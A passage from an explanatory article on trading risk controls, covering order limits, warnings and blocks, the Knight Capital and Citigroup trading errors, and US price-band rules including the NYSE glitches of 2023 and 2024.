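**Message rate.** Each order from the SEC's hypothetical runaway algorithm is worth $6,000 and would easily pass the first three checks if priced at the market in a heavily traded stock. A limit of 100 messages a second would stop the algorithm after a tenth of a second. Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a real runaway algorithm of this kind in 2012.

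A firm can weaken a rate limit by applying it separately to each connection. A client with five connections, each limited to 100 messages a second, can send 500 a second. FINRA found that some firms relied too heavily on several separate control systems and did not look at the total.

A $10 million limit on total exposure would stop the same runaway after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds, but only if the firm counts orders as it sends them. The SEC rejected a commenter's suggestion that the proposed rule count only executed orders, because exposure can build up too quickly.

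When most of a firm's orders go unfilled, the SEC lets its broker count open orders at a discount, provided the broker has a reasonable model and keeps checking its accuracy. Suppose a market maker has a $10 million limit and 200 open orders of $50,000 each, of which 2% normally execute. Counted in full, the orders use up the limit, but the expected trades come to only $200,000. However, a faulty program may start buying at any price, so that nearly all its orders execute. The limit would be most needed then, but the discount would far understate the firm's exposure.

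A broker can also divide a client's total limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a client with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 on each. The broker cannot use the client's unused limits on some exchanges as a reason to raise its limit on another. This is safe but inconvenient for a client who wants to make a $300,000 trade on one exchange.

### A typing error that passes

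Suppose a share last traded at $40 and a trader wants to buy 500 shares at that price, a total of $20,000. The firm uses the 5% price limit and the $2 million value limit from the table.

| Quantity typed | Value at $40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (correct) | $20,000 | Passes |
| 5,000 | $200,000 | Passes |
| 50,000 | $2,000,000 | Passes, exactly at the limit |
| 500,000 | $20,000,000 | Blocked |

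The value limit is 100 times the size of the intended order, so the trader can type one or two extra zeros without exceeding it. The price check doesn't catch these errors, because the price is correct in every row. It can also miss small pricing errors. It blocks an order at $44, which is 10% above the last sale, but if the trader means $40.14 and types $41.40, the order is only 3.5% above the last sale and passes.

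A threshold catches large errors and lets smaller ones through. How large an error must be to be caught depends on the order the trader meant to enter. For example, a $2 million limit would catch a single extra zero on an intended order of 20,000 shares for $800,000, because the mistake would raise the order to $8 million.

The loss from a missed error also tends to be smaller. The trader who bought 5,000 shares can sell the extra 4,500 and may lose a few hundred dollars if the price has barely moved. But a client who can normally spend $20,000 may find it painful to spend $200,000, even if the spending is reversed an hour later.

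Price checks can also miss the combined effect of a large order. Trading software often splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them one after another. If each child order to buy pushes the price up by 1%, a check against the last sale passes them all, although the price is up by more than 10% after ten of them. FINRA recommends checking child orders against a fixed benchmark, such as the last sale price when the first one was sent. With a 5% limit, that check would stop the fifth child order.

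### How firms choose the numbers

SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular credit or capital limit, how the limit meaningfully reduces its exposure, and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. FINRA still finds firms that cannot document why their limits are reasonable, and others whose limits are unreasonable for their type of business.

The most obvious adjustment is to set a different limit for each client. If the trader in the example rarely buys more than $20,000 of shares, his broker could set his limit at $100,000 and catch the order for 5,000 shares. A limit based on what he can afford would not catch it. A pension fund may have enough credit for a $50 million order when it meant to place one for $50,000, so the broker needs a limit based on the client's usual orders as well as one based on its credit.

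Detecting duplicates depends even more on the client. Some clients deliberately send the same order many times to split up a larger one. When firms complained that a check might reject such orders, the SEC told them to take account of the type of customer and its trading history.

Firms also vary limits by product. FINRA wants them to consider how many shares are available to trade and how quickly new orders replace those already filled. The speed of replacement matters when orders arrive in quick succession. The first buy order may use up all the sell orders near the market price, and the next, though no larger, then trades at much higher prices.

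Time of day mainly affects the reference price. The last sale in a busy share may be a second old at noon but hours old at three in the morning, and by then news may have moved the share's real value by well over 5%. A firm could use a wider price limit at night, but it would make sense to allow smaller quantities because there are fewer orders to absorb a mistake. FINRA recommends that controls cover every trading session and that firms have substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price, in case the best quotes or the last sale are missing.

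Substitute data, such as yesterday's price, can also be wrong. If a company splits each $40 share into four, the new shares should trade at around $10. A price check that still uses $40 will block correctly priced sales at $10 and allow a purchase at $40. FINRA suggests adjusting controls for events like stock splits.

It has also found firms that excluded whole types of order from their price checks, including some of the most aggressively priced ones, which are especially likely to move the price.

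A limit that is too tight stops correct orders. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 orders a day, its limits stop one correct order in 1,000, and one order in 100,000 contains a serious error. Over ten days, the limits will stop about 100 correct orders and, at best, catch one error. If each false alarm costs $50 in staff time and missed prices, the firm pays $5,000 to catch that error, so the limits save money only if the error would have cost more than $5,000.

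The calculation assumes that staff recognize the one real error among 101 alerts. They may well stop reading the alerts long before that one appears, as Mizuho's employee perhaps had. A tight limit can therefore catch fewer errors than a looser one if staff can dismiss its alerts.

A limit that is too loose doesn't disrupt daily trading, so nobody complains about it. The firm may discover the problem only when an erroneous order gets through, which is a good reason to test the limits deliberately. FINRA suggests testing different scenarios, such as a large order in a share that rarely trades or has a very high price, and checking that hard blocks actually stop orders.

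### Warnings, blocks and raised limits

Two limits make many of these problems easier to manage. The firm in the example could show a soft warning above $100,000 and apply a hard block above $2 million. The order for 5,000 shares would then trigger a warning, giving the trader a chance to notice the extra zero. The system would reject the order for 500,000 shares, and the trader could not override the block.

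A warning's value depends on what staff must do before the order can continue. FINRA describes "soft blocks" that require staff to follow written steps to decide what to do with the order and to record their reasons if they release it. A supervisor separately reviews whether those reasons were good enough, and the firm uses these reviews to judge its controls. If staff release almost every order, either the limit is too low or they are not checking the orders carefully.

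A hard block sometimes stops an order that the client intended, so someone must be able to let it through. SEC staff allow a broker to raise a credit or capital limit after it has blocked an order, if this is appropriate in the circumstances and the broker records its reasons. Only the broker may do this, even when the client is an affiliated company.

The European Commission has stricter rules for orders that a firm's checks have blocked. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the decision and a designated person must authorize it, so the trader cannot approve the order alone.

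Raised limits are dangerous mainly because people forget to lower them. Suppose the firm raises its value limit to $25 million on Monday for one large, correct order and leaves it there. On Tuesday the trader types 500,000 instead of 500, and the $20 million order passes. FINRA has found firms without adequate procedures for approving such changes, recording the reasons and returning limits to their old values. It recommends that firms with an automatic reset check that the reset happens on time.

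A firm may also need to override a check to send an order that corrects an earlier mistake, like the J-Com purchase that Mizuho's own terminal blocked. The European procedure would allow this, but two people would have to approve the order while the losses were growing. The same regulation requires firms to test their contact procedures periodically so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency.

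## How checks failed at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Knight Capital and Citigroup both checked their orders automatically, as the rules required, but still sent erroneous orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, and the bank sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Both firms had important limits on single orders but no hard limit on the total. Staff at both firms also did not act on system messages that could have revealed the error.

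### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm, traces the accident back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
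2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code in stages and missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.

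On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same switch started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

The faulty code processed only 212 small parent orders, but these led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would need to buy.

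Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

*Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reported that the firm first estimated its loss at $440 million and that its share price fell 75% over two days.

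### Why Knight's limits did not stop the trading

The average trade that morning was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have caught the error only if it were set impractically low. Knight checked customers' orders for mistakes before they reached SMARS, but those orders were correct. The error arose afterwards, and Knight had too few checks on the orders SMARS sent out.

SMARS did have a price limit. It could not buy at more than 9.5% above the best offer at the time the parent order arrived, or sell at more than 9.5% below the best bid. FINRA recommends this kind of fixed benchmark for child orders. However, the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that kind. Even if it had covered them, SMARS could have kept trading any stock whose price stayed within the range.

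Two simple sums would have exposed the fault. One compares the child orders with the parent order. Before SMARS sends another child order, it should check that

shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order.

Power Peg's old counter had partly checked the orders leaving SMARS against those that had entered it. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate replacement, such as a control comparing the two.

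The other check limits the firm's total exposure across all its positions and open orders. Knight had no automatic limit of this kind. It had position limits for some groups of traders, but these ignored open orders. It also had an account, with a $2 million limit, for trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The mistaken trades accumulated in this account, but the limit was not connected to SMARS, so exceeding it did not stop any orders.

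Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already, and it sent no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. An enforced $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS within the first second. That limit might have been too tight for normal business, but even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost around $7 million instead of $460 million.

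### The 97 emails

Knight also had a chance to find the problem before it lost any money. Around 8:01, SMARS began processing some orders for the new NYSE program that were meant for trading before the official opening. In response, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 emails by 9:30 that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC thought that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the accident. That is probably right, but the wording would not have helped much. Someone who remembered Power Peg as an old function might have been reassured to read that it was disabled, when the real clue was that a current program was producing messages about it at all.

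Knight had also drawn too narrow a lesson from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. Its formal review of its controls was also too narrow. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

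### Why most of Knight's trades stood

The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reports that the NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. According to the exchange's notice, quoted by NPR, it cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices 30% or more above or below that day's opening price.

One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that they rose as high as $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cancellation threshold as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A trade at $4.60, 28% above the opening price, therefore stood.

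Most of the other stocks had moved much less. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did more than half of the trading. Knight's eventual loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A 30% threshold is designed to catch absurd prices, but Knight lost most of its money through a very large number of trades at prices that were bad but not absurd.

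Knight wanted to cancel more of its trades, but the SEC held to the rules that exchanges had adopted after the market crash of May 2010. Better Markets, a campaign group, relays this account from the Wall Street Journal in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). *SEC* (2012), a bulletin from the law firm CMS, quotes SEC chairman Mary Schapiro as saying that "clearly defined rules" had guided the exchanges and given the market certainty. She later said she had no concrete plan to change the rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

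This was hard on Knight but seems fair to the people it traded with. They had bought and sold at prices close to normal, and most could not have known that a faulty program was on the other side. Cancelling 4 million trades would have moved Knight's loss to them.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

The events behind Citigroup's error began on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, when a client asked the bank to sell futures on a worldwide share index. A trader decided to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders entered together. The tool the trader might have used to build the basket was not working, so the trader entered the basket directly into the bank's order system.

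The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the system let traders set a basket's size either by its value in dollars or by the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket's value was

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion.

The regulators put it at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the result but looked at the one field that was wrong. This field normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price data was missing that morning and the system used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right number for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value.

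### How far the basket got

At 8:56 the order system checked the basket against its limits. Its two hard blocks rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, and they stopped 58 of the 349 orders.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
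| Still free to trade after suspensions | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup had no hard block on the
total value of a basket in London, though its New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA calls such a block the primary control against a basket of the wrong size, and it would have stopped every order. London's value block applied only to individual orders, with a limit of $2 billion each, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle have been worth almost $700 billion without triggering it.

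The $2 billion limit was also much too high. The trader's intended orders averaged about $166,000, so an average order could have been 12,000 times too large and still passed.

A better limit on single orders would have been enough to stop Citigroup's erroneous orders in 2022. The bank had a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume for orders sent directly to an exchange, but it did not apply the block to orders that went through its trading algorithms. The FCA found that doing so would have cancelled all the orders in the basket.

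But an error of this size is unusually easy to catch. If the trader had typed two extra zeros and created a $5.8 billion basket, the orders would have averaged less than $17 million each, and many of those in large companies might have been well below 95% of daily volume. A $4 billion limit on the basket would still have stopped all the orders.

The trading algorithm probably did more than the hard blocks to limit the damage. It was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it did not send the full orders to the market at once. Other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion while they were executing. Limits on the rate of messages seem to have caused most of these suspensions, since the *Final Notice* (2024) reports 234 alerts of that type. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, issued the notice.

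A check on price movements was less useful, suspending only eight orders. It suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. The bank had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk screen. The bank had taken on the exposure the client was selling, so the trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead the screen showed a fast-growing position of $800 million in the opposite direction. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

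By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, but it recovered quickly.

Before its 2022 error, Citigroup had a software failure much like Knight's. According to the PRA, staff asked in January 2021 for some checks to be switched off because another system was already performing them. A bug also switched off the checks on price, volume and duplicate child orders. In May 2021 the bank's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock, 1,066,493 in all. The exchange noticed the problem first, and the bank's own monitoring missed it because the disabled checks produced no alerts.

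### Dismissing 711 warnings

Before any of the basket reached the market, the order system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings. Sixty-five reported hard blocks, and the rest were soft warnings. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. The trader could select "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list.

The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read everything. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom. Because price data was missing, it reported only that the system could not find that value.

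People who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, a habit known as alert fatigue. There are signs of this at Citigroup. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly described a fault in how the system was about to send some orders. The trader told the bank that traders often received that pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. That year the bank's internal auditors also found that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft warnings.

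This evidence is suggestive but limited. Neither regulator cites research on alert fatigue or reports what share of warnings traders overrode, so the notices don't show whether traders who saw more false alarms missed more real errors. Citigroup could have found out by recording each override and checking whether the order later proved wrong. The answer would also be relevant to the concern that users approve an AI agent's requests by habit.

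The Citigroup trader in 2022 had another reason to ignore the hundreds of lines of warnings, having just seen a figure of 58 million that seemed to confirm that the basket was correct.

After dismissing the 711 warnings, the trader also clicked "OK" on a short final confirmation that showed the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The length of the warning list therefore cannot fully explain why the checks failed. Perhaps the trader treated the final confirmation as one more routine click.

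The bank's monitoring teams had similar trouble. The trading algorithm generated 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and a colleague from another desk was covering. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause, and it did not connect the fall with the bank's own orders.

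A separate team used software to filter alerts, an obvious remedy for having too many, and it removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

How a system arranges alerts can matter too. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk tried to buy and sell the same large block of shares at the same time, and the exchange rejected both orders for being too large. The monitoring system listed rejections without ranking them by size or linking related ones. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

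### Penalties and remedies

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, small next to its $460 million loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the Market Access Rule. The more demanding part of the settlement required an independent consultant to review how Knight installed new code, how its order routers worked, how it responded to incidents, and whether firm-wide capital limits automatically controlled the entry of orders. Knight then had to carry out the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives.

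The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling early. Together, the fines exceeded the bank's loss on the trades. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018 and treated the warnings as a reason for the penalty.

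The bank tightened four limits within two weeks of the accident:

| Control in London | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the value of a basket | none | $4 billion |
| Hard block on the value of each order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard block on order size, for orders sent to the algorithms | none | 95% of average daily volume |
| Price move that suspends an order | 15% | 5% |

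These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but many smaller mistakes could still get through. A trader who means to sell $58 million and types one extra zero creates a basket of $580 million, which is far below the new hard block. It exceeds the old soft limit of $100 million, so catching the error may again depend on whether the trader reads a warning.

The FCA wants warnings that make traders pause and review their orders, and it criticized the bank for letting traders override a long list of warnings without scrolling down. Requiring them to scroll would probably not help much on its own, because a trader can scroll through 40 screens without reading them. Requiring a colleague to approve the override would be more promising, since the colleague would not have seen the misleading figure of 58 million and might have asked why a routine hedge was worth $196 billion.

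The PRA also required an outside expert to review Citigroup's controls over share trading. The expert found that the bank tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA wanted tests that continue after a tester overrides a soft warning, to show how later systems handle the order. Such a test might have revealed before May 2022 that a trader could turn a typing error into $189 billion of live orders by clicking through two boxes.

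## Price bands and pauses while trading goes on

An order that gets past a broker's checks, as part of Citigroup's basket did, can still run into limits in the market. In the United States these come from the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which the exchanges and FINRA wrote after a crash in May 2010 and began using in April 2013. The plan sets a price band for each stock and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of its band.

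### How the band is calculated

A central computer, the processor, collects trades in a share from all the exchanges. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023), a filing by the New York Stock Exchange's general counsel, reproduces the rules the processor follows. The processor averages the prices of trades in the last five minutes, leaving out certain unusual types. It doesn't weight trades by size, so a trade of 100 shares counts as much as one of 10,000.

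The average changes with each trade, but the processor replaces the reference price only when the average has moved at least 1% away from it, and then keeps the new one for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the reference price stays the same. The day's first reference price is normally the opening price on the exchange that lists the share, and an auction usually sets that price.

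The band's width depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds and the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large American firms. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

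These percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 shares above $3. Funds that multiply an index's returns have their percentages multiplied too.

If R is the reference price and p the percentage, the band runs from R × (1 − p) to R × (1 + p). Suppose a Tier 1 share has traded 100 times in the last five minutes at an average of $50. Its band is then

$50 × 0.95 = $47.50 to $50 × 1.05 = $52.50.

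Someone now enters a huge sell order by mistake, with a limit of $40. The order can use up the bids down to $47.50, but no exchange may let it trade lower. If the best offer then sits at $47.50, the following happens:

1. The share enters a limit state. Trading may continue inside the band, and the processor stops updating the reference price.
2. If traders buy or cancel everything on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, the limit state ends and the processor calculates a new band.
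3. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a trading pause. For five minutes nobody may trade the share on any exchange, although traders can still enter and cancel orders.
4. The listing exchange then tries to reopen trading with an auction. The old band does not apply to the auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

The same steps apply in reverse when the best bid reaches the upper band.

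An error can also drag the band along with it. Suppose the mistaken order sells more slowly, and produces 60 trades at an average of $48.50 before the price gets to the edge. The five-minute average is now

(100 × $50 + 60 × $48.50) ÷ 160 ≈ $49.44.

That is more than 1% below $50, so it can become the new reference price, and the lower band drops to about $46.97. The plan therefore limits how fast a price can move, but not how far it can move in an hour.

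### What a pause buys and what it costs

At $47.50, nobody can tell from the price alone whether someone typed an extra zero or the company lost a lawsuit. An exchange has to be fairly sure a trade was an error before cancelling it, because the buyer loses the shares. It can pause trading without being sure, because a pause takes nothing from anyone who has already traded. During the five-minute pause, the seller can notice the mistake and withdraw the order, and everyone else can look for news. If there is none, the auction will probably bring the price back towards $50.

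A rule like this would have helped in the J-Com case, where staff in Tokyo hesitated to take away other people's chance to trade. J-Com's price fell to its lower limit within about three minutes, with hundreds of thousands of shares still on offer at that price. An automatic pause 15 seconds later would have come minutes before 9:35, the time by which the High Court found that the exchange could have halted trading. But the exchange's cancellation function was broken, so the faulty order would have stayed in the book, and someone would have had to extend the pause while they dealt with it.

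Price bands would have helped Knight Capital much less, because most of the prices it traded at did not move far or fast enough to hit a band.

Pauses hurt people who are trading on real news. If the company has lost a lawsuit and its shares are now worth $40, an owner who wants to sell immediately may find no buyers at $47.50 and have to wait more than five minutes for the auction. Anyone who buys at $47.50 in the meantime overpays, because the band has kept the price from falling to $40.

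Bands can also prevent a rarely traded security from trading at its current value. Jarkowski gives the example of a fund with a band of $9 to $11 whose assets gain value all morning. Nobody trades the fund, so its reference price stays at $10. By 11:15 the lowest offer is above $11, and a willing buyer can't accept it. In this situation, the listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. A pause helps here because reopening resets the band.

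### Evidence from the exchanges' data

Most limit states end without a pause. According to Jarkowski, the roughly 5,900 non-fund securities in Tier 2 had a combined 284 limit states and fewer than 15 pauses a day in 2021. The roughly 1,000 non-fund securities in Tier 1 had a combined 18 limit states a day and one pause about every three days.

It is harder to tell how many of the prices at the edge were wrong. The exchanges wanted to narrow the band for most Tier 2 funds from 10% to 5%, so they looked at trades priced between the two bands, which the narrower band would have blocked. They found 101,956 such trades from late 2019 to mid-2021. In 76% of cases, the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer had moved back from the trade price ten minutes later.

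That figure somewhat overstates the reversals, because a purchase normally executes above the midpoint, so a comparison with a later midpoint will show some reversal even if quotes haven't moved. By a stricter measure in the same study, the price was back inside the narrower band after ten minutes for 65% of the trades. For the other 35%, the narrower band might well have held up a genuine move. A reversal also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, since the price of a thinly traded fund can jump simply because few people are quoting it.

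The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024, objecting that the exchanges had pooled all the trades in their analysis, so a few heavily traded leveraged funds dominated the results (Federal Register, 2024). For many of the nearly 2,000 less active funds, narrower bands might have interrupted trading that reflected real changes in value. The exchanges had repeated the analysis by comparing midpoints with midpoints and reached the same conclusion, but this did not answer the objection about pooling.

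An early study by SEC staff found many limit states and pauses in Tier 2, a large share of them at the start of the day, and its data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. Part of the reason may be that the bands were then twice as wide around the opening. The exchanges have since removed the double width, and in 2022 they made the bands their main protection against erroneous trades in regular hours.

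### When the reference price is wrong or missing

The processor can correctly calculate a band around a wrong price. A rule filing by the exchange NYSE Arca, published in the Federal Register (2022), gives the example of a company that merges every ten of its $5 shares into one. The new share should be worth $50, but it opens at $5 because traders haven't noticed the change. The band is then $4.50 to $5.50, which blocks trades at $50.

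In another of the filing's examples, a $20 share reopens after a pause without an auction, and the only quotes left are a bid at $10 and an offer at $90. The reference price becomes the midpoint, $50, and the band runs from $45 to $55.

Something similar happened to a large part of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) on 24 January 2023. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces it to maintenance on a backup trading system the evening before. Staff meant to shut down the backup afterwards but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff thought they knew why and marked the check as passed.

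Overnight, the backup sent out empty quotes, with a price of zero, for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 listed securities. Because of those quotes, the main system registered the opening auctions as already complete. At 9:30 it skipped the auctions, cancelled the orders meant only for them, and matched the remaining orders. No price band restricted the first match in each security, and that match set the reference price.

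In 84 securities, the first price was far from prices elsewhere, so the price bands were wrong and trading in all 84 paused almost immediately. NYSE staff confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger the pauses, but they didn't find out why the bands were wrong. At 9:48 the exchange announced that its systems were operating normally. Its staff didn't discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

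The pauses still worked, and the exchange held reopening auctions in the 84 securities, apparently before anyone there understood the problem. But the pauses could not correct the trades that had already taken place, including some in a company whose price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds.

NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities (The Washington Times, 2023). A trade qualified only if the security had missed its auction, the trade happened after 9:30 but before the first bands arrived, and its price was outside the range the band percentages would have allowed. The exchange also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities as aberrant to exclude them from the day's high and low, according to its statement in Markets Media (2023).

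NYSE paid its member firms more than $5.77 million for their losses. In March 2026 it settled with the SEC for a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. It now checks whether each auction has happened, and a second person must approve before anyone marks a failed check as passed.

### Berkshire Hathaway at $185

On 3 June 2024, the published price bands were faulty. Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024) quotes NYSE as saying that a technical issue with the processor's bands triggered halts in up to 40 securities. Business Insider reported that the body overseeing the processor said a new software release might be to blame.

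The most dramatic case was Berkshire Hathaway's class A stock, the most expensive share on the American exchanges. At about 9:50 its price fell from around $622,000 to around $185 within seconds. A working 10% band would have stopped it near $560,000. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) describes what followed. Galik runs Interactive Brokers, which had tried to get some of the later trades cancelled, so he was not a neutral observer.

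NYSE halted the share for nearly two hours. It did not cancel the low-priced trades until almost 4 p.m., so the last published price stayed at about $185 throughout the halt. Many small investors entered market orders to buy, presumably hoping to pay that price. With so many buyers waiting, the share reopened at $648,000, and 98 seconds later it reached $741,971.

A 10% band around $648,000 would have had an upper limit of $712,800. For a trade at $741,971 to be inside the band, the reference price must have risen to at least about $674,500. Under the plan, the reference price after a reopening averages only the trades since then, so it can quickly catch up with a rising price. The share then dropped by more than $100,000 in seconds and closed at $631,110.

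The exchanges cancelled the trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. Longport's *NYSE responds to Berkshire Hathaway (BRK) "flash crash" incident* (2024) takes that figure from CNBC. It is exactly 3% below $622,390, which fits the 3% guideline for expensive shares in the clearly erroneous rules. NYSE issued similar notices for at least 12 other companies and funds.

The exchanges refused to cancel the purchases made at very high prices after the reopening, because those prices were within the published bands. Galik estimates that traders, brokers and the exchange lost tens of millions of dollars. NYSE compensated some firms, and some brokers compensated their clients.

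Here the halt made things worse, because it gave people two hours to act on a false price. Galik thinks many of them would have withdrawn their orders if NYSE had cancelled the bad trades before it reopened trading in the share. That seems right, and cancelling the trades first would have been an easy precaution.

He also proposed a narrower band for shares above $10,000, of 5% or $25,000, whichever is less. After a halt caused by a system fault, an exchange officer would name the last fair price, which would initially count heavily in the reference price, with its weight fading over five to ten minutes. With a reference price of $622,000, the upper band would have been $647,000, low enough to prevent the run-up. But if real news arrived during the halt, the officer's price would slow the share's move to its new price.

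### Bands in overnight trading

The ordinary price-band plan applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The overnight sessions planned for December 2026 will run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) lists the five conditionally approved exchanges: Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. The main New York exchange is keeping its present hours. Four private trading systems already operate overnight, and Mondaq cites an SEC staff estimate that overnight trades make up about 0.9% of share volume, after growing 359% in a year.

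Cruder bands will apply overnight. The SEC approved them as a temporary measure on 5 August 2026 in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* gives the proposed formula. Each evening the listing exchange takes two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $50 and last traded at $52 would have a band of $40 to $62.40 all night.

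The band must also extend at least $3 from the reference price for any share that closed at $1 or more, which widens the band for shares below $15. A $5 share can trade from $2 to $8. For a share at $3 or less, the lower band would be at or below zero and would not protect a careless seller.

Overnight trading will also have no automatic pauses. According to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*, a listing exchange can choose to halt trading in a stock, but the halt lasts for the rest of the session and ends without a reopening auction. This is a much more serious step than a five-minute pause, so an exchange may be slow to take it overnight.

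The bands end at 4 a.m. so that companies' early announcements can move prices freely. The exchanges regard these measures as a first phase. According to their filing on the LULD Plan website, they will collect data on overnight trading and use it to propose new protections.

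## When a completed trade is cancelled under the US clearly erroneous rules

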